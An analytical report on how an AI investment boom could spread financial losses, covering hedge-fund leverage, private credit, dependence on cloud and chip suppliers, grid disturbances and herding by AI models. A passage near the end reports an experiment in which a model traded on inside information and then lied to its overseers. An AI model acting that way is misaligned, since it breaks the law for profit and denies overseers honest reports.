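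### How margin calls, withdrawals and bank loans spread losses

Hedge funds would probably have to sell first. Their leverage was at a record high in November 2026, and according to 樊, they use the borrowed money to trade US government bonds and interest-rate derivatives as well as shares. A fund that borrows from a broker must keep enough of its own money in the position. If it falls short, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral.

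Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of chip shares, bought with $300 million of its own money and $700 million borrowed from a broker, who requires the fund's own money to make up at least 25% of the position. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund has $200 million of its own money in a $900 million position, or 22%, so it must sell $100 million of shares. But brokers often raise their requirements when prices become volatile. If this broker now requires 40%, the fund can keep only $500 million of shares and must sell $400 million. The higher requirement adds $300 million of sales to the $100 million caused by the fall in price.

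In March 2021 Archegos, the family investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, failed to meet margin calls on large bets on a few companies' shares. Several banks had financed those bets, each without knowing how much the others had lent. Together they lost more than $10 billion, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse. The wider market was little affected. The collapse is evidence that banks can badly misjudge a leveraged client and that the financial system can absorb such a client's failure.

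A fall in AI shares could also disrupt the government bond market. In a November 2025 speech, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, named hedge funds' growing role in the US Treasury market as one of the financial system's main vulnerabilities. In one popular trade, a fund buys Treasury bonds, mostly with overnight loans, and sells futures contracts on the same bonds to earn the difference in price. That difference is so small that the fund needs a lot of leverage to make the trade worthwhile. A fund that has lost money on chip shares may have to sell its Treasuries to raise cash. In March 2020, when many investors sold Treasuries at once, the Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of them within weeks to keep the market working.

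Investment funds can also be forced to sell assets even if they haven't borrowed. Many corporate bond funds let investors withdraw on any day, although the bonds may take much longer to sell at a good price. Investors who leave early are paid from the fund's cash, which leaves the rest holding the assets that are hardest to sell, so everyone has a reason to withdraw quickly. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026) singles out these funds as vulnerable because they hold little cash. Private credit funds that cap withdrawals avoid a fire sale, but investors who can't get the money they need from them may sell other assets instead.

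Banks have some protection when they lend to private credit funds, because a fund must repay its bank before its investors get anything. Suppose a fund has lent $100 million to software companies, using $30 million from a bank and $70 million from investors. If the loans lose 24% of their value, the fund still has $76 million, enough to repay the bank in full. The investors' stake falls to $46 million, a loss of 34%.

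Now suppose one institution owns the whole stake and borrowed $35 million against it. Its debt was half the value of the stake and is now 76%, so its lender asks for cash, and the institution sells listed shares or bonds to raise it. A loss on private loans can thus push down public markets even though no bank has lost money. According to Treasury Today, Cook argues that links with leveraged firms "create more channels" for unexpected losses in private credit to spread.

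Estimates of how much banks have lent to these funds differ in coverage. Continuum Economics cites an IMF estimate of $497 billion in loans to private equity and private credit in mid-2025, and does not consider this exposure a major problem for global banking. Banks also borrow from non-banks, and the ECB found that euro area banks as a group owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them. If funds and insurers needed cash, they might withdraw deposits or stop buying bank bonds, which would make it harder for even a bank with no AI loans to fund itself.

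### What published scenarios have found

The most detailed public scenario covers the euro area. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), an ECB study, simulates a severe shock in three stages, each adding to the one before.

| Stage | What the ECB staff assumed |
|---|---|
| Private credit | 10% of loans default and lenders lose half of those; for software, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
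| Other risky debt of software companies | The same software losses on leveraged loans and high-yield bonds |
| Market reaction | Shares fall by 30% and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value |

Direct losses were small because euro area institutions hold little private credit. It makes up about 2.3% of insurers' assets, 1.4% of pension funds' and 0.2% of banks'. Even if all of insurers' private loans had gone to software companies, the assumed losses would equal only about 0.6% of their assets.

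Losses were larger after all three stages, at 5–6% of total assets for pension funds and about 4% for insurers, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Banks lost no more than 1.3% of their equity. Most of the damage came from the market reaction, but the staff chose the size of that reaction rather than deriving it from the loan losses. The exercise therefore shows that institutions would lose far more in a 30% fall in shares than on their private loans, but not that trouble in private credit would cause such a fall.

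Cera and colleagues expect pension funds and insurers to cope, because they invest for decades and their customers can't all demand money at once. They usually do, but British pension funds came close to disaster in September 2022. Many had used derivatives and borrowing to match their assets to future pension payments, and when government bond prices fell, they had to find collateral within days. They sold bonds into the falling market until the Bank of England stepped in and bought £19.3 billion of them.

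The scenario also held the prices of investment-grade bonds constant. The hyperscalers borrow mostly through such bonds, so the scenario leaves out the main kind of AI debt. Its figures for private credit may soon be out of date. Cera and colleagues cite market estimates that private lenders could provide up to 30% of the $3 trillion that data centres need over the next few years. That would be up to $900 billion, on top of a US private credit market of about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024. Euro area exposures are concentrated in a few large institutions, so the averages are a poor guide to losses at the worst-hit bank or insurer.

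In January 2026, IMF economists estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points. This is a noticeable slowdown, but much milder than Gopinath's scenario, mainly because the IMF assumed a smaller fall in share prices than in 2000. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, said in November that staff had started to model AI scenarios, including a disappointment and a growth boom.

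### Who loses if AI succeeds

Lenders can lose even if AI succeeds. The ECB's private-credit scenario is closer to a boom than to a disappointment, and its staff assigned the worst losses to software companies because investors had begun to fear that better AI would ruin those companies' business.

That fear moved markets early in 2026. On 3 February, days after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude agent do legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters, an information company, fell about 16% and shares in LegalZoom, an online legal service, fell almost 20%. Press accounts put the day's losses across software, data and financial companies at about $285 billion. Bank shares also fell early in the year, partly because investors thought AI might disrupt the banks' own business.

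For listed software companies with little debt, this was mostly a problem for shareholders. But private equity firms had bought many smaller software companies with loans from private credit funds. By common estimates, software made up a fifth to a quarter of US private lending. Lenders liked these companies because customers renewed their subscriptions year after year.

Suppose a software company has yearly sales of $200 million and costs of $130 million, which leaves $70 million to pay $50 million of interest on a $500 million loan. A rival uses AI to build a similar product, and the company has to cut its prices by 15%. Sales fall to $170 million while costs stay the same, so it has only $40 million to pay the same interest. If a buyer would now pay eight times those earnings, the lender could seize the company and sell it for $320 million, losing 36% of the loan. The ECB's assumed loss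 of 80% is plausible, if harsh, because a failed software company leaves behind code and customer contracts, and AI may have made both nearly worthless.

Banks have made some of these loans themselves. The Chicago Fed found that 26% of large US banks' commitments to software companies, about $50 billion, went to borrowers rated B or below, up from 14% in 2019. Such borrowers have little room to absorb a setback. Energy and semiconductor companies with those ratings accounted for $15 billion of the roughly $275 billion committed to the two industries. Few of the software companies were behind on their payments in late 2025, but that was before the worst of the share-price falls.

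From the start of 2026, investors in private credit asked to withdraw large sums from business development companies without waiting for defaults. Some of these funds paid everyone in full, while others enforced their caps on withdrawals.

A lender with loans to both data centres and software companies cannot rely on gains from one to offset losses on the other, even though AI's success should help data centres as it hurts software companies. A successful data centre repays only the loan and the agreed interest, however large its profits. If half of the lender's loans are to software companies and that half loses 24%, the whole portfolio loses 12%, because the data-centre half pays no more than it would have done anyway. A shareholder who owned both would have some protection, because gains on the data centres could make up for losses on software.

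The hedge fails altogether if AI succeeds and is cheap to run, because the lender could then lose on both halves of its portfolio. The Chicago Fed staff warned that more efficient models could reduce demand for chips and energy. If businesses could run excellent models for very little money, software companies would face many new competitors, while laboratories and data centres would earn too little to repay their debts.

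AI's success could also cause credit losses if workers who owe money lose their jobs. So far the evidence of job losses is limited. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, and the gap has not closed since. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Both studies cover AI that was much weaker than what employers can buy now.

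People in their early twenties seldom have mortgages, so their difficulties have cost lenders little. Lenders would lose more if AI replaced well-paid workers in their forties. US households owe about $19 trillion. As an illustration, if people who owed 2% of it lost their jobs, a third of that debt went into default, and lenders recovered 60% of the defaulted debt, lenders would lose about $50 billion, which they could absorb. If AI replaced workers who owed 20% of the debt, the loss at the same default and recovery rates would be about $500 billion. That is close to the banks' hypothetical losses in the 2025 stress test, though non-banks and government agencies would bear some of it.

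Household finances still looked sound overall in November 2026. Most homeowners had considerable equity, according to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's findings, but the share of car loans in arrears was well above its median. In Europe, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) notes that weaker demand for labour could create difficulties for vulnerable households.

| Who bears the loss | If AI disappoints | If AI succeeds |
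|---|---|---|
| Households | Savings in AI shares; jobs in construction and elsewhere | Pay and jobs in the work that AI takes over |
| Pension funds and insurers | Shares, high-yield bonds and data-centre debt | Software loans, mostly through private credit funds |
| Private lenders | Loans to developers and on chips | Loans to software companies |
| Hedge funds | Borrowed bets on AI shares | Borrowed bets on the companies AI displaces |
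| Banks | Developers and the funds that lend to them | Weak software borrowers, the funds that lend to them, and household loans |

### Whether 2000 or 2008 is the better comparison

Those who expect a contained slump point to how well banks did after 2000. The US stock market lost roughly $7 trillion between its peak in March 2000 and its low in October 2002. Telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to lay cables defaulted one after another, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in US history up to then. Yet only 15 US banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined, compared with 297 in 2009 and 2010.

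The losses that set off the later crisis were much smaller. In April 2008 the IMF expected losses of about $945 billion on US mortgages and related credit, around a seventh of what shareholders had lost earlier in the decade. But many owners of mortgage debt, like Lehman, had bought it with very short-term loans.

Private credit today somewhat resembles the subprime mortgage market. Cera and colleagues note that private credit totaled $1.4 trillion in 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion in subprime mortgages in 2006. But private credit equaled only 4.7% of yearly US output, compared with 10.9% for subprime. Private credit funds also borrow little, about 30% on average in the United States, and most of their investors have committed their money for years. Euro area banks have much smaller exposures to private credit than they had to subprime mortgages, and they now hold more capital.

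The case for a repeat of 2008 rests on borrowing that these averages miss. A software company borrows from a fund, the fund borrows from a bank, and an investor may borrow to buy a stake in the fund. Each lender can believe it has a comfortable safety margin, even though all of them depend on the same company's sales. Cera and colleagues acknowledge that debt can build up this way. They also found that a growing share of euro area companies with private loans do not earn enough to cover their interest, a trend absent among companies that borrow from banks.

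Opacity also caused trouble in 2007. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities, and banks became reluctant to lend to one another. Private credit funds that limit withdrawals in 2026 look similar, but their investors agreed to the limits when they invested. The 2025 defaults of the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor are more worrying. Both had borrowed against their assets, possibly fraudulently, and several large banks lost money.

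Guarantees are another parallel with the 2008 crisis. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities. It collapsed in September 2008 largely because its contracts required it to hand over cash as those securities fell in price, long before most of the losses had occurred. Chip designers and hyperscalers have also guaranteed other companies' debts, but Meta has to pay only if it leaves its Louisiana campus, and Nvidia only if a tenant in Ohio fails to pay. A fall in the market price of data centres would not by itself force either company to find cash. The comparison with 2008 would be much stronger if other AI guarantees had terms like AIG's.

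Central banks may also find it harder to help than they did after 2000. During 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%, which made debt cheaper and kept the housing market strong. In November 2026, according to the ECB, major central banks were raising rates because of high energy prices, and investors expected further increases. Central banks would probably cut rates in a crash, but more slowly if inflation was still high.

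On balance, the crash of 2000 is a better guide than that of 2008 to what banks would lose directly. Banks have plenty of capital, and much of the AI debt belongs to investors who cannot demand early repayment. The situation does resemble 2008 where lenders can demand repayment at short notice, so an analyst should sort AI investors' debts by how soon they fall due as well as by size. By that test, overnight loans to a few large hedge funds are more dangerous than the $27 billion of bonds on Meta's campus, which mature in 2049, even if the funds have used much of the money to buy government debt.

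## Mapping dependence on a few suppliers of cloud, models, chips and power

If the cloud provider that runs a bank's payment system has an outage, payments may stop within seconds, however much capital the bank has. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of substitutes as one of five usual sources of systemic risk, and warns that reliance on a few AI providers can create single points of failure. A dependency map helps an analyst find these points.

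### How to draw a dependency map

The analyst starts with a service that people need, such as "customers can send money and it arrives the same day". The next step is to list the suppliers without which the service would stop, and then those suppliers' own suppliers. For each one, the analyst estimates how long the service would keep running if the supplier stopped, and how long it would take to switch to a substitute. The length of the outage is then

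outage = min(S, R) − T

where S is the time needed to switch, R is the time until the supplier's service works again, and T is how long the bank can manage without it. If the result is negative, customers notice nothing.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI model to screen every payment for fraud. An AI laboratory runs the model in the same cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) as the bank's payment system.

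| Supplier | What it depends on | Payments stop after (T) | Time to switch (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | The local grid; the cloud company's own databases and login systems | Seconds | 6 hours, to another region |
| AI laboratory | The same cloud region | 10 minutes, when the queue of unscreened payments is full | 30 minutes, to the bank's old fraud rules |
| Local grid | Power stations and their fuel | 48 hours, when the data centre's generators run out of diesel | 6 hours, to another region |
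| Chip maker | Factories in Taiwan | 3 years, as servers wear out | 5 years, to build factories elsewhere |

If the laboratory's model fails for a day, payments stop for 20 minutes. If the bank had scrapped its old fraud rules to save money, payments would stop for 23 hours and 50 minutes. The old rules catch less fraud, but they are valuable here because they can be working within half an hour.

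If the whole cloud region fails for 14 hours, payments stop for about six. A bank that has decided it can tolerate only four hours needs a faster but more expensive way to switch, such as a second copy of the system that runs all the time in another region.

Adding a second laboratory may protect the bank less than it seems to. Suppose each laboratory's model is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. If the failures were independent, both models would be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. But if both laboratories use the same cloud region, and outages in that region cause half of each one's downtime, the bank loses both models for more than four hours a year.

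To assess the financial system, the analyst combines the maps of many banks and looks for suppliers that most of them share. The analyst also checks the substitutes, because a six-hour switch works only if the second region has spare machines, and it may not if hundreds of other customers move there on the same morning.

### How concentrated cloud, models and chips are

Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was slightly smaller than a year earlier. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, had entered the top ten.

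Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. Synergy's rounded figures give about 1,360 for the cloud market, below the 1,800 threshold for what US authorities call a highly concentrated market. But this measure was designed to assess pricing power, where it matters whether customers could switch suppliers next year, whereas during an outage they need another supplier within hours.

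Much computing takes place outside the cloud. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate that the cloud handled 36% of all computing workloads in 2025, the same share as companies' own sites. If the three largest providers' share of cloud workloads matched their share of cloud spending, they would run a little over a fifth of all workloads.

The best-known estimate of AI model use, published in December 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. Changing models is usually easier than changing clouds, because the customer sends and receives text whichever model it uses. The bank would still have to check that the new model didn't block too many legitimate payments. Customers get some practice at switching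 because laboratories regularly retire old models, but a government order could withdraw a model with much less notice.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. It makes most of them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC's first new factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, but a year later Nvidia's latest chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for final packaging. A map of dependence therefore needs to show where chips are packaged as well as where they are etched.

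A blockade of Taiwan would hit financial markets long before it disrupted bank payments. Chip designers would have little to sell, hyperscalers could not equip the data centres they had agreed to rent, and investors would sell the shares of both at once. Payments would continue that year because servers already in use would keep working. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output.

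Lesser shocks have done little lasting damage. After a severe earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its factory equipment working again within ten hours. A long interruption to Taiwan's energy supply would be harder to manage. The island imports nearly all its energy and usually stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas. Some of that gas comes from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. The Bank of England reported that the strait's closure during the 2026 Iran conflict disrupted commodity supplies worldwide. A map of chip supply should therefore include gas shipments.

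The memory shortage of 2026 affected companies through prices. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. As the three companies shifted production towards AI customers, ordinary memory became scarce. In February the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise by at least 90% in one quarter. New factories take two years or more to build. A bank that used no AI still had to pay more for new servers and laptops, but its existing machines kept running.

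The suppliers whose failure would stop payments soonest are not those with the largest market shares. Ranking suppliers by market share alone would put TSMC far above AWS, even though a bank that could operate for years without new chips might stop working within a minute of losing its cloud.

### What the CrowdStrike and Amazon failures showed

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was worldwide.

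CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing during startup before they could receive a fix, and staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. About 97% were working again six days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million, while its main US rivals recovered sooner. Using CrowdStrike's 78 minutes as the repair time would have underestimated Delta's outage by days.

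The Amazon outage of October 2025 developed differently. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October in the company's northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two copies of a program that maintained internet addresses interfered with each other and left a database service's address blank, so that customers and many of Amazon's own systems could no longer find the database.

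Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the address by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. Amazon keeps track of its physical servers with a system that relied on the database. When the database came back, that system had to re-register so many servers that its attempts timed out before they finished. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. Later, new machines came into service before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks then failed on working machines and took them out of use.

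Amazon ended the outage at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. The original fault accounted for less than three of those hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the messaging service Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems. Mintlify's *AWS US-EAST-1 Regional Control Plane Outage* (2025) also lists Lloyds Bank and Britain's tax authority, HMRC, among the customers affected.

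For about an hour and a half, customers in every region could not log in to Amazon's Redshift data service with one common type of account, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. A European bank that kept all its data in Europe could therefore have lost access to it.

But much of the region kept working. Machines that customers had started before the outage continued to run, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies. A bank that needed neither the database nor new machines that day might have noticed little.

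### War damage to data centres in the Gulf

Cloud companies protect customers against fires and power cuts by dividing each region into availability zones, which are separate sites that customers can set up to take over if another fails. In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

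The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that recovery plans relying on spare zones failed as a result. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) adds that government bodies relied on the damaged services.

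In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The same was true of data held only in Bahrain, where the damage extended across several zones and exceeded what Amazon's services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In the formula, R is infinite for such data, so the result depends on whether the customer can switch.

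Amazon said that most customers had been able to resume work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Some countries prevent banks from preparing this way by requiring them to keep customer data within the country. In a small country, all the permitted sites may be within range of the same attack.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. Gulf banks with no military role lost services because they shared a supplier with one side in the war. An analyst should therefore ask who else uses a supplier, as well as where its buildings are.

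### Electricity in both directions

When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over immediately and last long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators often have enough fuel for a day or two, and can run longer if lorries deliver more. This protects the data centre's customers, but data centres now use so much power that a sudden switch to backup can disturb the grid.

Grid operators have to match supply and demand continuously, and they have always planned for the sudden loss of a large power station. They had less reason to plan for a sudden loss of demand. If customers disconnect without warning, power stations produce too much electricity for a moment, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise.

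The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated such an event in northern Virginia. Its *Incident Review* traces the event to a lightning-protection device that failed on a transmission line at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment handled them all correctly.

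But many of the data centres had controls that counted disturbances. If three occurred within a minute, the site switched to backup power and stayed there until staff reconnected it. The third fault came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down, and no wider failure followed.

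In a larger event on 22 July 2026, a single line fault in northern Virginia caused data centres using 2,970 megawatts to disconnect, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. More worryingly, this raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. As with forced selling in a falling market, each site that disconnected to protect itself made conditions worse for the others. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or almost 4%, the largest such loss in PJM's history. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine of the 30 minutes allowed and reported no significant effect on reliability.

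High voltage can do much more harm. In April 2025 it caused power stations in Spain to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher still, until almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Data centres did not cause that blackout. Many shops could take only cash, but most customers had electricity again by the next morning, and there was no financial crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that the failure of an AI system controlling a grid or telecoms network could quickly become a financial crisis by paralysing digital payments. The Spanish case suggests that, for this to happen, a blackout would have to last longer than a day or come when the financial system was already in trouble.

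In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data-centre power systems at AWS, blames the disconnections on settings that made sense for each building. Switching to batteries costs an operator almost nothing, while an interruption to its computers can be very expensive. Companies copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. Savalia wants data centres to coordinate their settings with the grid's.

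Six days before the 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) described the draft standards, which cover computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November. But PJM had said in August that the first set of standards would not require data centres to stay connected through short disturbances. It expected that requirement in 2027.

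### Whether an insolvent supplier would stop its services

A supplier that runs out of money may keep operating for months or years. In the United States, a company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can stop paying most of its old debts while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Cyxtera, which ran data centres around the world, filed for Chapter 11 in June 2023. It kept serving customers and sold most of its business to the investment firm Brookfield.

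When the British computing company 2e2 collapsed in January 2013, its administrators asked customers for almost £1 million to keep its data centres open, and warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. Later that year the US storage company Nirvanix gave customers about two weeks to remove their data before it closed.

Whether an AI laboratory keeps running in bankruptcy depends mainly on whether serving existing customers brings in more cash than it costs. Suppose a laboratory receives $5 billion a month from customers. It spends $3 billion on the computing needed to serve them, $3 billion on research and $1 billion on debt, so it loses $2 billion a month. In bankruptcy it could suspend the research and the debt payments and make $2 billion a month, so its creditors would want it to stay open. But if a price war had halved its revenue to $2.5 billion, it would still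 lose $500 million a month after suspending them. To keep the service running, someone would have to subsidise it or customers would have to pay more.

A laboratory's customers have one advantage over 2e2's, because another company can run the laboratory's model files. Hyperscalers already offer many of the leading models through their own clouds, and one of them might keep offering a failed laboratory's model if its contract or a bankruptcy court allowed it. The model would slowly fall behind its rivals, and security flaws might go unfixed if the staff left, but the bank would have time to switch to another supplier.

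A data-centre developer's bankruptcy should usually be less disruptive, because its lenders rely on the tenant's rent and so have good reason to keep the site running. If the site is unfinished, however, construction may stop. Small cloud companies are probably the most vulnerable suppliers, because they may have neither profitable operations nor a richer company willing to take over. For each supplier, the analyst should record whether its current customers cover its running costs and who could legally replace it.

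### Whether large providers are safer than the systems they replaced

Banks that ran their own computers also had serious failures. In June 2012 a botched software update at Royal Bank of Scotland disrupted accounts for about 6.5 million customers, some of them for weeks. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform built by its parent's technology company, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking. Nine of Britain's largest banks and building societies told a parliamentary committee that they had at least 803 hours of technology failures from many causes between January 2023 and February 2025.

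Large cloud companies can afford more engineers, more sites and better security than most banks, so a typical customer should have fewer outages. This is the strongest argument against treating concentration as a danger in itself. But fewer outages at each bank do not necessarily make the whole system safer.

Suppose 100 banks run their own systems, and each is down for 20 hours a year at random times. The chance that even ten are down at any given moment is practically zero, and a customer whose card fails can use one from another bank. Now suppose all 100 move to a single cloud that is down for only five hours a year. Each bank's downtime falls by three quarters, but all the banks now fail at the same time, so for five hours a year nobody can pay by card.

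A five-hour outage would probably be tolerable. Central banks can keep payment systems open late, and depositors would have little reason to suspect that any one bank was insolvent, since all would have gone offline together for an obvious technical reason. After five days, employers would miss wage payments, and banks that had counted on incoming money would need to borrow. The comparison therefore depends less on total downtime than on how often many banks would be down together for several days.

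No outage of a major cloud company has yet stopped a large country's payments for that long. Most have lasted hours, which supports the case for large providers. The damage in the Gulf lasted far longer, but it affected two small regions, and most customers could move elsewhere. That record may not hold, because AI is making attacks on software easier. In July 2026 the Bank of England called on companies and authorities to reconsider whether key technology providers were resilient enough. The ECB's Frank Elderson has raised a related concern about Europe's reliance on outside suppliers for both technology and energy, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*. A European bank that moved from one American cloud to another would be better protected against a software fault like Amazon's, but not against a dispute that cut off both.

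## Testing whether firms using the same models would act alike

Two banks with separate cloud providers can still get into trouble together if they use the same AI model to decide when to sell assets or stop lending. Such a monoculture is risky because firms with similar models tend to make the same errors. Unlike in an outage at a shared supplier, which stops firms' systems, the firms may all sell while every system is running normally.

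### Why each firm can look safe on its own

Suppose 50 banks each use an AI model to manage their cash. On 1% of days, a bank's model raises a false alarm and the bank stops lending to other banks. If the models err independently, the chance that ten or more banks stop lending on a given day is about one in 14 billion. If the banks share one model that reacts identically at every bank, all 50 stop together two or three times a year. A supervisor who examines any single bank finds the same 1% error rate in both cases.

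Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If n firms' losses each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average loss is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With no correlation between firms, pooling 50 of them cuts the variance to 2% of a single firm's. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 31%, and adding more firms can't take it below 30%. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a similar result for losses in the worst cases when many AI agents share a model. Their proof shows that a floor exists, but their numbers are illustrative and don't establish how high it is.

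Firms can share data and objectives as well as a model. Danielsson points out that most of them buy data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P, and that switching to a freely downloadable model helps little because its developers trained it on much the same material. Every bank also wants cash when its survival is in doubt. In August 2007, hedge funds with similar computer-driven strategies had to unwind them at the same time. One Goldman Sachs fund lost about 30% in a week, although the stock market as a whole barely changed.

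### Danielsson and Uthemann's mechanisms

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI amplifies old weaknesses such as leverage and scarce cash. One mechanism is speed. A firm that faces a shock can stay or run, which means selling and withdrawing money. If most others are going to run, the firm does better by running first. When Archegos collapsed, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Nomura was slow and lost $2.87 billion. Danielsson expects AI to shorten such episodes from days or weeks to minutes or hours. An AI system also has more reason to run if it predicts that a central bank's help will come too late.

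Crises that develop quickly can also end quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated selling drove the main US share-index futures down by more than 5% in under five minutes. A five-second pause in trading stopped the fall, and most prices recovered within half an hour.

AI systems could also coordinate without exchanging messages. If one withdraws money from a market, prices move, and the others may treat the move as information and withdraw too. Systems that keep learning would in effect train one another. They could learn to absorb shocks together, which would make markets calmer, but Danielsson thinks shared models make a joint run more likely.

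A third mechanism is that a bank tells its AI to protect the bank, but nobody tells it to avoid harming the financial system. The rules for individual banks are written down, but what the whole system needs in a crisis often becomes clear only during the crisis. Fines and prison also don't deter software. Danielsson cites an experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues told a model to obey securities law and maximise profit. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers.

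Finally, there is little data on crises. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) estimates that they occur once every 43 years, so models learn mostly from ordinary days. Users come to trust the models on those days, but the models are least reliable in a crisis, when the stakes are highest. Human traders have seen few crises too, but Danielsson argues that people differ more from one another than models do, which steadies markets. Researchers have begun to test that claim.

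### Experiments with AI depositors and investors

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all copies of the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and a computer used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. The bank paid from its cash first and then sold assets at a loss. The bank would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs. In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

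| Model | Bank survived (of 5 runs) | Company repaid its debts (of 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0 | 0 |
| GPT Terra | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 3 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 2 |

Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was a real possibility, so the failure rates are not forecasts. They also had no human players for comparison and never mixed models. The differences between the columns are more informative. DeepSeek's depositors never brought down the bank, but its lenders always brought down the company, so an authority cannot certify a model as calm after testing it in only one scenario.

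The failure rate also depended on the rules, falling to 26% when depositors could form a coalition and promise to leave their money in. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank and found that insurance had a similar effect. In that simulation, 81.3% of uninsured AI depositors withdrew, compared with 34.5% of insured ones.

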